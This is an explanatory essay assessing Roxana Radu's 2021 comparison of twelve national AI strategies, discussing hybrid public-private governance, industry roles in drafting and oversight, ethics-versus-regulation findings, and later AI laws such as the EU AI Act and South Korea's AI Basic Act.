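# Roxana Radu's "Steering the governance of artificial intelligence": how twelve national strategies divide power between states and companies

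## What the article asks and how it reads twelve strategies

*Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) is an article by Roxana Radu, a scholar of internet governance, in the journal *Policy and Society*. Radu compares the first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategies of twelve governments, including those of Canada and China. She argues that these governments mixed public and private authority, preferred ethical principles to binding rules, and deliberately left open who was responsible for what.

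A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's priorities for developing, using and governing AI, whether or not it includes funding. Early surveys used narrower definitions. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, a survey for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, counted only "coordinated" sets of policies, and so left out the United States, which funded AI research without an overall plan. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) left out innovation and digital plans in which AI was not the main subject. Canada released the first comprehensive strategy in March 2017, a year after South Korea had issued one for a single sector. Dutton found 18 strategies by November 2018, and the AI Index found 32 in its 2021 report. By mid-2025 more than 80 countries had one, according to Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026). Radu (2024), in *The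 second generation of national AI strategies*, counted eight governments that had revised theirs. A country's original document is its first-generation strategy, and the revised one is its second-generation strategy. Radu's 2021 article covers only the first generation.

Governments wrote AI strategies partly because they wanted a share of the expected economic gains. Dutton cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add US$13 trillion to economic activity by 2030. Radu puts more weight on worry, arguing that state interest gathered around the need to control the side effects of new technologies, above all their effect on inequality. Dutton's tally of 18 strategies does not fit this account well. Eight put the industrial use of AI first and seven put research first, while inclusion came last among the eight policy areas he compared.

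When the article appeared, Radu was a postdoctoral fellow at the Geneva Transformative Governance Lab and had written the book *Negotiating Internet Governance* (2019). She is now an associate professor at Oxford and has written a World Bank working paper on the same subject as the article, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026). Her background matters to the argument because companies, engineers and states have long shared the work of running the internet, and she expected to find something similar in AI.

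### Neither retreat nor return

Radu's research question is: "How do states choose to design AI governance arrangements?" Two ready answers existed, and she rejects both.

According to the first account, the state has retreated. Governments in the United States, Britain and Japan funded early AI research, then withdrew the money in the early 1970s when results disappointed. Companies took over with "expert systems", programs that applied if-then rules in narrow fields, and the private sector has led ever since. According to the second account, the state has returned, and the evidence is newer law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which carries heavy penalties, and the rules for self-driving vehicles.

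Radu objects to the retreat story because states never really left. They kept funding basic research that businesses later exploited, helped create the markets in which AI firms grew, and began to use AI in their own offices. She objects to the return story because the new laws each cover one use or one kind of data and do not reorder the relation between governments and companies. Both stories also rest on the premise that governments gain power as companies lose it, and vice versa. Radu thinks the two have been becoming more intertwined, and she needs a theory that can describe that.

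### From three ways of governing to two dimensions

Radu starts from three familiar forms of governance. In a hierarchy, an authority decides and others comply. In a market, buyers and sellers strike deals. In a network, actors who depend on one another cooperate without a common superior. Radu describes the purpose of each in its pure form as the public interest for hierarchies, profit for markets and a mixture of goals for networks.

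Radu then uses the idea of an institutional logic, meaning the aims, values and practices that guide a type of institution. She takes it from the sociologists Roger Friedland and Robert Alford by way of Skelcher and Smith's *Theorizing Hybridity* (2014), a study of public and nonprofit organisations. They propose that hybrids are "carriers of multiple institutional logics", whereas earlier writers had called an organisation a hybrid if it combined features of, say, a charity and a firm. One of Skelcher and Smith's examples is a restaurant in Hartford, Connecticut, that trains disadvantaged young people. Its staff have to sell meals, serve a neighbourhood mission and meet the government priorities that come with its public money, all at once.

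Radu extends this idea from organisations to the governance of a whole technology. Hybrid governance, in her sense, is an arrangement in which public and private actors govern together and their roles and aims become hard to separate. In delegation, by contrast, the roles stay clear, as when a ministry hires a firm to run its website. Her best example of hybrid governance is a proposal in the French strategy that public authorities build digital platforms in certain sectors before a dominant private company captures the value. The proposal is hybrid because it pursues a public aim with a method that technology companies made famous.

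Skelcher and Smith distinguish five kinds of hybrid. An organisation can keep its logics apart in separate units, keep them apart in separate but linked bodies, borrow the practices of a new logic while the old one remains dominant, blend several logics into something new, or stop functioning because its logics conflict. The French platforms look like the third kind. Radu applies the idea of hybridity to twelve countries without sorting them in this way, so a reader learns that each is hybrid but not which kind it is or whether the differences matter.

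A deeper worry is that everything may turn out to be hybrid. Skelcher and Smith raise this objection to the older economic theory, which placed hybrids on a line between pure market and pure hierarchy. Almost no real arrangement is purely one or the other, so nearly all of them count as hybrids. Skelcher and Smith adopt institutional logics partly so that hybridity can be common without being universal. Radu knows the objection and answers that researchers should study hybridisation as a process, in which sources of authority keep mixing and rearranging. But she then finds several logics at work in all twelve strategies. Without a description of what a non-hybrid strategy would look like, this finding is weaker evidence of hybridity than it sounds.

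Radu's last theoretical concept is functional indetermination, which means leaving open which actor, public or private, performs which governing task. She takes it from Jean-Christophe Graz's *Hybrids and Regulation in the Global Political Economy* (2006), which compares modern hybrids with mythical ones such as the Sphinx, whose parts are all familiar but which is hard to classify as a whole. Graz argues that this ambiguity gives non-state bodies authority they did not have before. For example, if nobody has settled who sets a technical standard, an industry committee can set it. Graz was writing about regulation across borders, where no government is in charge. Radu applies the idea within states, where governments can assign the tasks, and she treats vagueness there as a decision that preserves freedom of action while the technology is uncertain. Koç University's announcement of her talk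 on the same study used the phrase "purposeful design".

From this theory, Radu derives two dimensions for comparing strategies. One is the regulatory approach. The other is the redefinition of roles, meaning whether a strategy gives governments and companies new functions, or new bodies in which to share them. The redefinition of roles follows directly from the theory, but the regulatory approach is more loosely connected to it. Her introduction calls this dimension only "regulatory approach", while in the theory section it becomes the question of when hybridisation begins and whether the mixed values fit together. A plausible link is that a state acting as a hierarchy legislates, whereas a state that shares industry's aims prefers guidance. But a government might also choose guidance for purely public reasons, for instance because it does not yet know what to forbid.

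The regulatory dimension separates hard tools from soft tools. Hard tools are binding, enforceable laws and regulations, such as the GDPR. Soft tools are guidelines, voluntary commitments, advisory bodies without enforcement power, and ethical principles such as the AI principles that member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. Radu calls the two approaches "rule-based" and "ethics-oriented". She grants that they could coexist but treats them as regimes built on different values.

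### Choosing and reading the documents

Radu began with a list of all national strategies released by February 2019. She kept those written in English or available in an official English translation, then dropped any that dealt with AI alongside other digital technologies. Twelve remained: Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

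Germany qualifies because its government published a strategy in November 2018, three months before the cut-off, an English version exists, and the strategy covers only AI. Denmark meets the other criteria but is excluded because its Digital Growth Strategy covered AI as one technology among several. Australia's Innovation Strategy was excluded for the same reason. Dutton had counted both countries as having fully funded AI strategies, so the boundary is a matter of judgement. Excluding them probably weakens the support for Radu's thesis, because Dutton describes both strategies as mainly about getting AI into business, where one would expect public and private aims to mix.

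She then applied qualitative content analysis, which compares documents by classifying their passages under chosen themes. She first searched for keywords such as "authorities", "public interest", "private sector", "industry", "role" and "responsibility". This found some relevant passages but missed others, because remarks on the division of labour could appear anywhere from the preamble to the action points, so she then read the documents closely, in context.

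Radu's article is inconsistent about which documents it covers. She writes that she includes final strategies "with or without committed resources", but shortly afterwards says that she analyses prescriptive plans with funding attached, as opposed to general guiding documents. Dutton, whom she cites for the distinction, classed five of her twelve strategies (those of Japan, China, the United Arab Emirates, Finland and Sweden) as guiding documents, unfunded when first announced. Guiding documents are vague by nature because they are meant to advise policymakers on what to do later. Some of the indetermination Radu finds may therefore come from the type of document and have little to do with a choice about AI.

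Dutton distinguishes France's official strategy, which President Macron announced in March 2018 with €1.5 billion in funding, from the report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani on which it was largely based. Radu writes that France delegated its strategy to one person, which suggests that she was reading Villani's report. If so, her French quotations, including the one about platforms, are an adviser's recommendations, which the government did not necessarily adopt in full.

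The language rule narrows the sample and is less strict than it looks. Radu calls the translations official in the main text, but says in a footnote that NGOs and think tanks supplied some of them. She does not list which. This hardly matters for a broad question, such as whether a strategy provides for an ethics council. It matters more in a study of how carefully worded documents assign responsibility, because a finding can rest entirely on the difference between "should" and "must", and that difference may come from the translator.

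All the countries but China were high-income, and none of the twelve was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. This is partly because of which countries wrote strategies early, but Dutton's list already included Mexico and India, and India's 2018 paper was in English and about AI. Radu's stated rules do not explain India's absence, unless she excluded the paper because India had labelled it a discussion paper and she used only final documents. She acknowledges the gap in general terms and calls for work on developing countries. The findings therefore describe rich countries that wrote strategies early, plus China, and twelve countries are too few to show whether wealth, political system or the size of the local AI industry explains the differences among them.

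Radu's reading of the strategies is the hardest part of the article to check, because the article contains a keyword list but no codebook (the written rules by which a researcher assigns passages to themes), no counts, and no mention of a second reader who classified the same text. Some of her claims are still easy to test against the documents, such as the claim that ten of the twelve strategies emphasise ethical principles, with China and the United States as the exceptions. Her claim of "a high degree of functional indetermination" is harder to test, since she does not define what a low degree would be. The keywords she names concern actors and roles, and apart from the very general "policy", none concerns regulation, law or ethics. Her best-known finding, that governments preferred ethics to rules, therefore seems to rest on close reading alone.

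Radu's 2026 study partly fixes this. It compares 25 countries across income levels and regions on eight named themes. Ethical concerns and regulatory orientation are now separate themes, so a country can be strong on both, whereas the 2021 contrast tended to place each strategy on one side or the other.

### What the wording of a strategy can show

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) ask a different question about the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which are in Radu's sample. They also call strategies a "hybrid", but they mean a mixture of policy and storytelling, whereas Radu means a mixture of public and private power. They read more documents per country, 14 across the four, including a speech by Macron and American defence papers.

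Bareis and Katzenbach found much the same story in all four countries. Each country first presents AI as inevitable, either as a historic break or as the next chapter in a proud national history. It then argues that international competition makes AI necessary, because a country that hesitates will lose prosperity and security. Finally, it describes the future as uncertain, full of hopes and dangers, and so in need of leadership. They point out that the last step fits badly with the first, because if nobody can stop AI, it is unclear what is left for leaders to decide. The stories differ only on what AI is for. Germany stresses manufacturing, France a humanist mission, the United States free enterprise and China social order. Each country then spends money in line with its story, which may lock it into the path the story described.

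Radu reads broad, unspecific roles for government as a deliberate arrangement with industry. They could also be a by-product of promotional writing, since a text that presents AI as inevitable and urgent is unlikely to specify which regulator can block its use.

A document alone cannot settle which reading is right, because it does not record why its authors left something out. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies, totalling 1,068 pages. They also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on such texts and drew on one author's six months of observation inside three drafting committees. Unlike Radu, they set out their coding step by step, and they checked it with software that scores the emotional tone of sentences. They used machine translation for strategies that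 had no English version, and two of them read the results for errors, so they did not have to exclude a country because of its language.

Bucher and colleagues mainly found that the strategies appeal to emotion. The documents attach values to AI, tie those values to national pride and daily life, and then combine fear with hope to create urgency. Belgium's strategy moves from "exciting times" to the risk of "falling behind" within two pages. The researchers' interviews matter more for Radu's argument. One adviser described setting "very generic goals" to create something like a political mandate for action. Bucher and colleagues also found that drafters were deliberately ambiguous about their audience because the same text had to reach ministries, companies and the public.

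The adviser's account is the best available support for the view that the vagueness was deliberate, but it is rather different from Radu's claim. The adviser left things general so that the government could act later. Radu's "functional indetermination" implies that governments meant to keep the division of labour with companies open, and the interviews don't show that. There were also only three interviews, all about European strategies, so they could not establish it for Singapore or China.

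Omissions from a strategy are even harder to interpret. Radu notes that only China, France and the United States mention military interests in AI, and she rightly does not conclude that the other nine had none. Omissions about law call for the same caution. Five of her twelve countries belonged to the European Union when their strategies came out. The EU had adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied to companies there from May 2018, so these governments had less need to promise rules on personal data. A reader who looked only at their strategies would miss rules that the countries already had or would soon have. A strategy may also omit spending that is announced later. Dutton lists China's plan as unfunded when first announced, but the government later announced a US$2 billion AI park.

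A strategy is good evidence of what a government wanted others to believe about its priorities, which new bodies it promised and whom it named as partners, but much weaker evidence of who holds power over AI in that country. Learning that requires looking at the people involved, starting with the company representatives who, Radu reports, often helped write the strategies.

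## Who wrote the strategies and who was to oversee AI

### Company figures among the drafters

Radu reports in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* that some governments held long consultations with each sector when writing their first AI strategies, while France gave the job to one person and Finland to a group of experts. Company representatives, she writes, were often "driving" the process. For example, Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook contributed to the AI Sector Deal, Britain's plan for its AI industry, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former head of Nokia, worked with the Finnish drafters. The entrepreneur Chang Byung-gyu led South Korea's Committee of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which in Radu's account had 25 private-sector members and 5 officials.

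Radu concludes that hybridity was "embedded from the start". If industry plays a leading part in drafting a strategy, business aims enter the text alongside public ones before any oversight body exists, and nobody has to say how much power each side should have. Industry representatives also sit on the oversight bodies, which Radu thinks adds to an existing concentration of expertise in private hands.

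The Korean example is weaker than it looks. Son, in *Videogame developer Bluehole's chairman recognized by South Korean government*, reported in 2017 that the committee had 20 civilian members, including Chang, and five officials, so 25 was probably the total. The civilians did not all come from companies, since the private members named in Asia Economy's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* include several professors alongside managers from SK Telecom and Kakao Mobility. Radu dates South Korea's first strategy to 2016, but Chang took up his post in August 2017, so his committee can't have written that document, though it may have shaped later ones. However, she understates her case by calling Chang a former entrepreneur, when he was still chairman of the games developer Bluehole.

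The British and Finnish examples show that people from industry took part in preparing the strategies, but not what those people changed. Finding that out would require comparing successive drafts with what companies had asked for, which Radu does not do.

### How far governments consulted the public

More people contributed to the French strategy than Radu suggests. Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, report that a public consultation before its release drew 1,639 participants and 2,407 contributions. People could comment on proposed actions, suggest others and discuss them with one another. The strategy referred to their comments, but the government did not say how it had responded to specific ones.

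Aaronson and Zable wrote their study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They started with a data set of 68 countries and the European Union, 43 of which had an AI strategy by October 2022. They searched public records and contacted the responsible agencies to find out how each government had consulted its citizens. They then coded the consultations on 14 indicators, such as whether the government released background documents and whether it explained how it had used the comments.

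Only 18 governments had tried to involve their citizens, and 13 of them had issued an open invitation to comment. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after the text was finished. Comment periods averaged about a month, and some lasted two weeks. On a scale that runs from informing the public to giving it the final decision, only Chile reached "involve", meaning officials worked with the public throughout.

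There is firm evidence that comments shaped the final text in three of the 13 countries with open invitations, namely Chile, the United States and Uruguay. The study counts Germany as a fourth, but Germany is not on its list of 13 because it consulted only organisations. The German government never explained how it used the comments, so Aaronson and Zable infer an effect from the space the strategy gives to the comments.

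Of the 18, only France, Germany, Britain and the United States are also in Radu's sample. The German figures support her picture of industry influence. Of the 88 organisations that commented in 2018, about 52% were from the private sector, 27% were professional organisations and 11% were NGOs. In the United States, businesses sent 37% of the 46 responses and NGOs sent 13%. After reading the responses, American officials added a strategy to expand public-private engagement, so in this case consultation made the plan more hybrid.

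However, the public's absence does not prove that companies took its place. In Ireland, researchers and academics made up 46% of those who commented, and businesses only 16%. Aaronson and Zable relied mainly on what governments had published online, and they acknowledge that their sample is not representative of the world. Their study is good evidence that ordinary citizens had little influence, but it cannot show which group had the most influence.

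### Offices, ministers and councils

The strategies also set out who would oversee AI. China, Japan, France and the United States gave the work to existing ministries, each within its usual field. Britain created the Office for AI, a joint unit of its business and digital departments, and the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for AI. Canada and Germany channelled research through CIFAR and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, existing bodies that academia and industry run together.

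Many governments added advisory groups. Britain planned an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Germany a Data Ethics Commission, Singapore an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and Sweden a Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics. These groups had loose mandates, and most strategies did not say who their members would be. Radu concludes that what the groups could do would depend on whom governments appointed.

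Radu reports that industry generally held at least a third of the seats on oversight bodies, and that academia and business usually dominated them. She also reports that NGOs and rights groups had less of a voice, for instance in Britain and Canada. The strategies rarely included AI users among the groups to consult; Finland's was an exception. Radu gives no table of members, so readers have to check the one-third figure body by body.

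Britain's AI Council roughly fits this pattern. The government's page *AI Council* lists 19 members, six of them under the name of a company, including BT, Mastercard and DeepMind. A seventh, Paul Clarke, had worked for the online grocer Ocado, which brings the share from business to a little over a third. Academics and research institutes had about eight seats. No member came from a rights group or a users' organisation, although one worked for the philanthropic body Luminate. Members formally spoke for themselves, not their employers.

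The council is harder to see as an oversight body. Its stated aims were to encourage dialogue between industry, academia and government, advise on policy, share expertise and work on public perception, including by tackling "negative perceptions" of AI to boost confidence in it. The council had a fairly clear mandate to advise and promote, and no power to supervise anyone. Radu tends not to distinguish unclear mandates from weak ones, but only an unclear mandate counts as functional indetermination, her term for leaving open whether public or private actors perform a task.

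### France picks its sectors

France is Radu's richest example, but it only partly supports her argument. According to her, the French strategy commits the state to four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. It deliberately leaves out banking and insurance, on the grounds that private initiative already drives AI there and any state involvement "would be undesirable".

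At the sector level, this division of labour makes clear where the state intends to act and where it intends to stay out. If all the strategies had been written this way, "a high degree of functional indetermination" would be the wrong description of them.

The division of roles is less clear inside the four chosen sectors, where public authorities were to introduce "platformisation" before a dominant company did. A digital platform connects suppliers with customers and collects data as they deal with each other. Each new user makes the platform more attractive to the next, so one platform can take most of the market, which the French text calls a "winner takes all" logic.

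Radu presents this as a case of state and market coming to share goals, but the goals in this passage conflict, because the state wants to keep something that a company would otherwise take. This is competition by commercial means rather than partnership. The places to look for indetermination in France are the practical questions that the passages Radu quotes leave open, such as who would run a health platform, who would control its data and on what terms companies could use it.

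### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Radu calls functional indetermination a "deliberate" property of AI governance. Her evidence is that governments claimed broad roles without concrete measures to carry them out, that the new bodies had loosely defined powers, and that the results were similar across countries. She takes the similarity as confirmation that governments chose to leave things open.

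I don't need bad faith or a plan to explain any of it.

Haste could have produced the same texts, since Radu notes that governments finished their strategies in a fairly short time. Compromise could have too, because Aaronson and Zable describe strategies as the product of bargaining among many actors inside and outside government. A third possibility is that governments did not know enough, since a ministry that does not yet know what AI will do in hospitals can hardly say who should supervise it there. Similar results across countries fit all of these explanations, and they would also appear if governments had copied one another.

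Some of the wording suggests a choice. The need "to factor in the regulatory framework for later use", in the German strategy, sounds like intentional postponement. But a government can postpone a rule without leaving open who will eventually make it. Radu is also more cautious in her conclusion than in her abstract, calling hybridity "both an intention of the government and an outcome of the fast AI developments". If fast development was enough to produce it, the intention may have added little. Drafts from which officials had removed a named authority, or interviews in which they explained why, would be much better evidence.

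Sun and Chen (2025) write in *Destined for Balance* that studies of national AI documents, including Radu's, "scarcely explain why" states choose centralised or decentralised governance. Radu asks a slightly different question, but the criticism also applies to her paper, which describes the arrangements in twelve countries without testing what caused them.

Their own explanation is based on eight states, five of which are in Radu's sample. They score from 0 to 1 how far each state belongs to categories such as "high income", then look for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The combination of high income and strong AI research goes with decentralised governance, as in the United States, China and Germany. Weak research capacity goes with centralised governance, as in Russia and Brazil.

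Sun and Chen identify a real gap in Radu's article but do not fill it. Their result is fragile because, under a stricter threshold, income and research sufficed for decentralised governance only when combined with a high level of ethical risk. Their measure also ranks China as the most decentralised of the eight, ahead of the United States, partly because it counts local AI policies and open models. Even a sound explanation of centralisation would not show whether governments were vague on purpose.

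### What became of the British and Korean bodies

The later history of these bodies is another test of whether governments left roles open to keep their freedom of action. If they did, they should have used that freedom.

Britain's AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), an official laid out plans for a "more flexible structure" in which the technology department would consult experts "on an ad hoc basis". Members could stay on as individual advisers. The minister Paul Scully later told Parliament that the members' terms had ended and that the department wanted a wider range of advice (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

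This is clearer evidence of deliberate flexibility than anything Radu quotes from the strategies. Graz had argued that ambiguity gives authority to non-state bodies, but here the flexibility benefited the government. The AI Council had no basis in statute, so ministers could let it lapse.

The Office for AI, which Radu described as permanent, also stopped being a separate body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023, absorbed it into a policy directorate, according to the government's page *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

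A new AI Taskforce, with a broader and more explicit mandate than the old office, now directs the strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the AI minister leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop points out that the minister's responsibilities are split between two departments and calls for "more clarity of responsibilities". The AI office that Britain planned eight years earlier was also to be shared by two departments. Dunlop's criticism concerns confusion within government, not the division of responsibilities between government and companies.

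South Korea eventually moved in the opposite direction. By 2021 the prime minister co-chaired its Fourth Industrial Revolution committee, which had 13 government members and 19 private ones, according to Koo's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*. A new government decided to abolish it in 2022, according to Kim's *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. In September 2024 the president launched and chaired a committee devoted to AI, with 30 private-sector members, according to the presidential office.

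The present National AI Strategy Committee dates from September 2025. Digital Today reported that it became a statutory body in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect. The act has a separate article on the committee's functions. According to Money Today (2026), the committee oversees and coordinates AI strategy across ministries as well as giving advice. More than 150 private members attended the presentation of its first-year results. South Korea has given the committee a clearer mandate while keeping private members closely involved, which suggests that a government can share the work of governing AI and still define who does what.

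## Ethical principles and binding rules

Radu's best-known finding is that governments began with ethics and postponed law. In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, she reports that ten of the twelve strategies, all except those of China and the United States, emphasised ethical principles. She found scarce references to regulation or "red lines", and writes that governments from China to Germany placed very few restrictions on developing or using AI.

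Radu calls ten of the twelve strategies ethics-oriented, but she does not describe either of the other two countries as having chosen binding rules. China, one of the two, is an awkward exception because its plan of July 2017 set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, which commits the government to both rules and ethical principles.

### Why governments put off regulation

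Radu thinks governments feared stifling innovation and did not know how the technology would develop. Some governments state these worries openly in their strategies, so this part of her explanation is well supported. South Korea's government tells policymakers to "remove regulatory obstacles to innovation", and Finland's writes that legislation "should naturally also support the change".

Radu also sees a habit in governments' reluctance to act early on AI, likening it to how they regulated the internet only after security and legal problems had become widespread. The comparison comes from her own earlier research, not from the strategies, but it can be tested, since it implies that binding rules on AI will come only after the harm is obvious.

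The French strategy, which Radu quotes, suggests another motive that she does not list among her reasons. It describes ethical considerations as "lagging behind practice" but necessary "for the acceptance of AI". A government that wants people to accept AI has a reason to publish ethical principles even if it does not want to restrain anyone.

### Ethics washing

Critics call the cynical version of this "ethics washing", which means adopting the language of ethics to avoid regulation. Radu takes the term from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who also warns of "ethics bashing", or giving up on moral argument about technology because companies have abused it.

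Radu's main evidence is an inventory of 160 sets of AI principles and guidelines compiled by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The private sector had proposed most of the commitments, and AlgorithmWatch complained that they lacked enforcement mechanisms. The inventory is good evidence that companies made many unenforceable promises, but little evidence of why governments wrote their own principles. To show that a government was ethics washing, one would have to show that its principles replaced a law it would otherwise have passed, most obviously by examining what it did after adopting them.

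The EU is the clearest case of principles leading to law. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, made up of 52 experts from various sectors, issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019 and a set of policy and investment recommendations two months later. Neither document was binding, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines and lists their seven principles, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

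European governments also already had a binding law, the GDPR. Radu notes that it governs how organisations collect and store personal data, and that Article 15 lets people ask for information about the logic of an algorithm. Some lawyers read this as a "right to explanation", which Radu considered untested in practice. The EU's Court of Justice tested it in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the system had used their personal data.

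### What happens when researchers count

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, studied a larger set of strategies, from 22 countries and the EU, using documents available by the end of 2020. With trained assistants, they recorded every policy measure they could find, 1,829 in all, and classified each by type. Their sample includes eight of Radu's twelve countries, but not Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or the United Kingdom.

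They found 158 hard measures, such as laws and directives, and 146 soft ones, such as guidelines and frameworks. The slight majority of hard measures seems at first to contradict Radu.

I don't think it does.

The hard measures include immigration laws to attract skilled workers, which are binding but don't restrict any AI system, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The 146 soft measures leave out much of what Radu calls soft. Djeffal and colleagues put ethics councils and advisory boards in a separate class of 144 institutions, and certificates, standards and labels in another class of 63. With these added, soft tools could outnumber hard ones by as much as 353 to 158, although some of the institutions may have had real powers.

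Both figures are small compared with the 941 financial measures, 816 of which were direct public investments. Comparing only ethics and rules overlooks that the governments in this sample mostly planned to spend money on AI.

Djeffal and colleagues then used the mix of measures to describe four roles for the state. An entrepreneurial state invests heavily to develop AI, while a regulatory state controls its risks by law. A market-oriented state leaves development to companies and encourages it with light incentives, and a self-regulation-promoting state lets industry control the risks itself. They scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on each role, and a strategy could fit several.

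Thirteen strategies resembled the entrepreneurial state and thirteen the regulatory state; ten of these resembled both. Nine resembled the self-regulation-promoting state and eight the market-oriented one. The main divide was therefore between governments that took an active role and those that held back. Most of the active governments planned both to promote AI and to regulate it.

Among Radu's countries, China (0.75), Germany (0.63) and Finland (0.62) lean towards the regulatory role, and South Korea (0.54) barely does. France, Japan, Sweden and the United States fit the self-regulating role better. Radu had classed Germany, Finland, France, Japan, South Korea and Sweden as ethics-oriented, so her label hides a difference in how active these governments meant to be.

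The regulatory score should be read with care because it also rises with new institutions and with measures to collect and monitor data. A government could raise its score by setting up an ethics council. The French and Swedish strategies contained only 21 measures each, against 219 in China's, so a few coding decisions could change their scores noticeably. France's result is also odd, because it scored only 0.33 as a regulatory state even though its measures of authority were mainly direct regulation.

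About a fifth of the measures (400) referred to the responsible development of AI, for instance by protecting rights or involving the people affected. Their share of a strategy had little to do with the role the state played. This result is more damaging for Radu, who holds that ethics and rules belong to regimes with different values. If they did, one would expect concern for responsibility to cluster in some kinds of state.

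In a wider set of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021, ethics and regulation each appeared in 24. (The published count gives the total as 34, but the set contained 31.) "Regulation" included guidelines, standards and plans to review existing law as well as new statutes, so a strategy could be counted without proposing any prohibitions.

The largest count comes closer to Radu's finding. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. They coded 74 national strategies that they could obtain in English, including revised versions, and recorded the passage behind each coding decision. Of the 74, 68 included ethical use of AI as a principle, fewer than 30 included a focus on legislation or regulation as an approach, and only 23 included human rights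 as a goal.

Faveri and Bhasin warn that countries may be adopting the same ethical language without equivalent commitments, which they call a form of ethics washing. Their numbers measure the gap between principles and approaches, but not governments' motives. Some gap would appear even if every government were sincere, because a government can endorse a principle such as privacy in a sentence, whereas a legislative programme needs ministers, drafters and votes.

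The counts differ mainly because the researchers used different criteria. About three-quarters of the 31 strategies mentioned regulation, while fewer than half of the 74 met the stricter test of making it a main approach. Adopting a law with penalties is a stricter test still, and counting strategies cannot measure it. Radu's finding holds as a claim about emphasis, since governments nearly always endorsed ethics and often discussed regulation but seldom said what they would forbid.

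### What governments have since made binding

The table shows Radu's classification alongside the AI-specific law that followed. The entries for Canada, China, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom are current as of the start of 2026, and the others as of December 2026.

| Country | First strategy emphasised ethics? | Binding AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, France, Germany, Sweden | Yes | EU AI Act, partly applicable; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
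| South Korea | Yes | AI Basic Act since January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year |
| Japan | Yes | AI promotion act of 2025, without penalties |
| China | No | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023), generative AI (2023) and labelling (2025) |
| Canada | Yes | No general act; a directive covers automated decisions by federal departments |
| Singapore | Yes | No general act; a ban on deepfakes of election candidates |
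| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No general act; data rules for AI in Dubai's financial centre |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No general act; regulators apply existing law |
| United States | No | No general federal act; some state laws, including California's on advanced models |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year Radu's article appeared and two years after the expert group's guidelines. That was faster than one would expect from her comparison with the internet, and before ChatGPT made generative AI a public concern.

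The act sorts AI systems by risk and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

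Most of the act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the demanding ones for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as sorting job applications start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them partly because technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. She considers the act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive, a problem that the delay does not fix.

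The late standards for the EU's AI Act are good evidence for Radu's idea of hybrid governance. Under the act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Both are private associations with industry experts on their committees. The two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. The law could not work as planned until they had finished their work. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026. It directs developers to a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to meet their binding obligations.

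South Korea once wanted to remove regulatory obstacles but now has a general AI law. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide by the US Commercial Service for American exporters, describes the law's main duties. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect safety or basic rights. Operators of high-impact systems must also manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Developers have further duties if training a model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the model meets other criteria.

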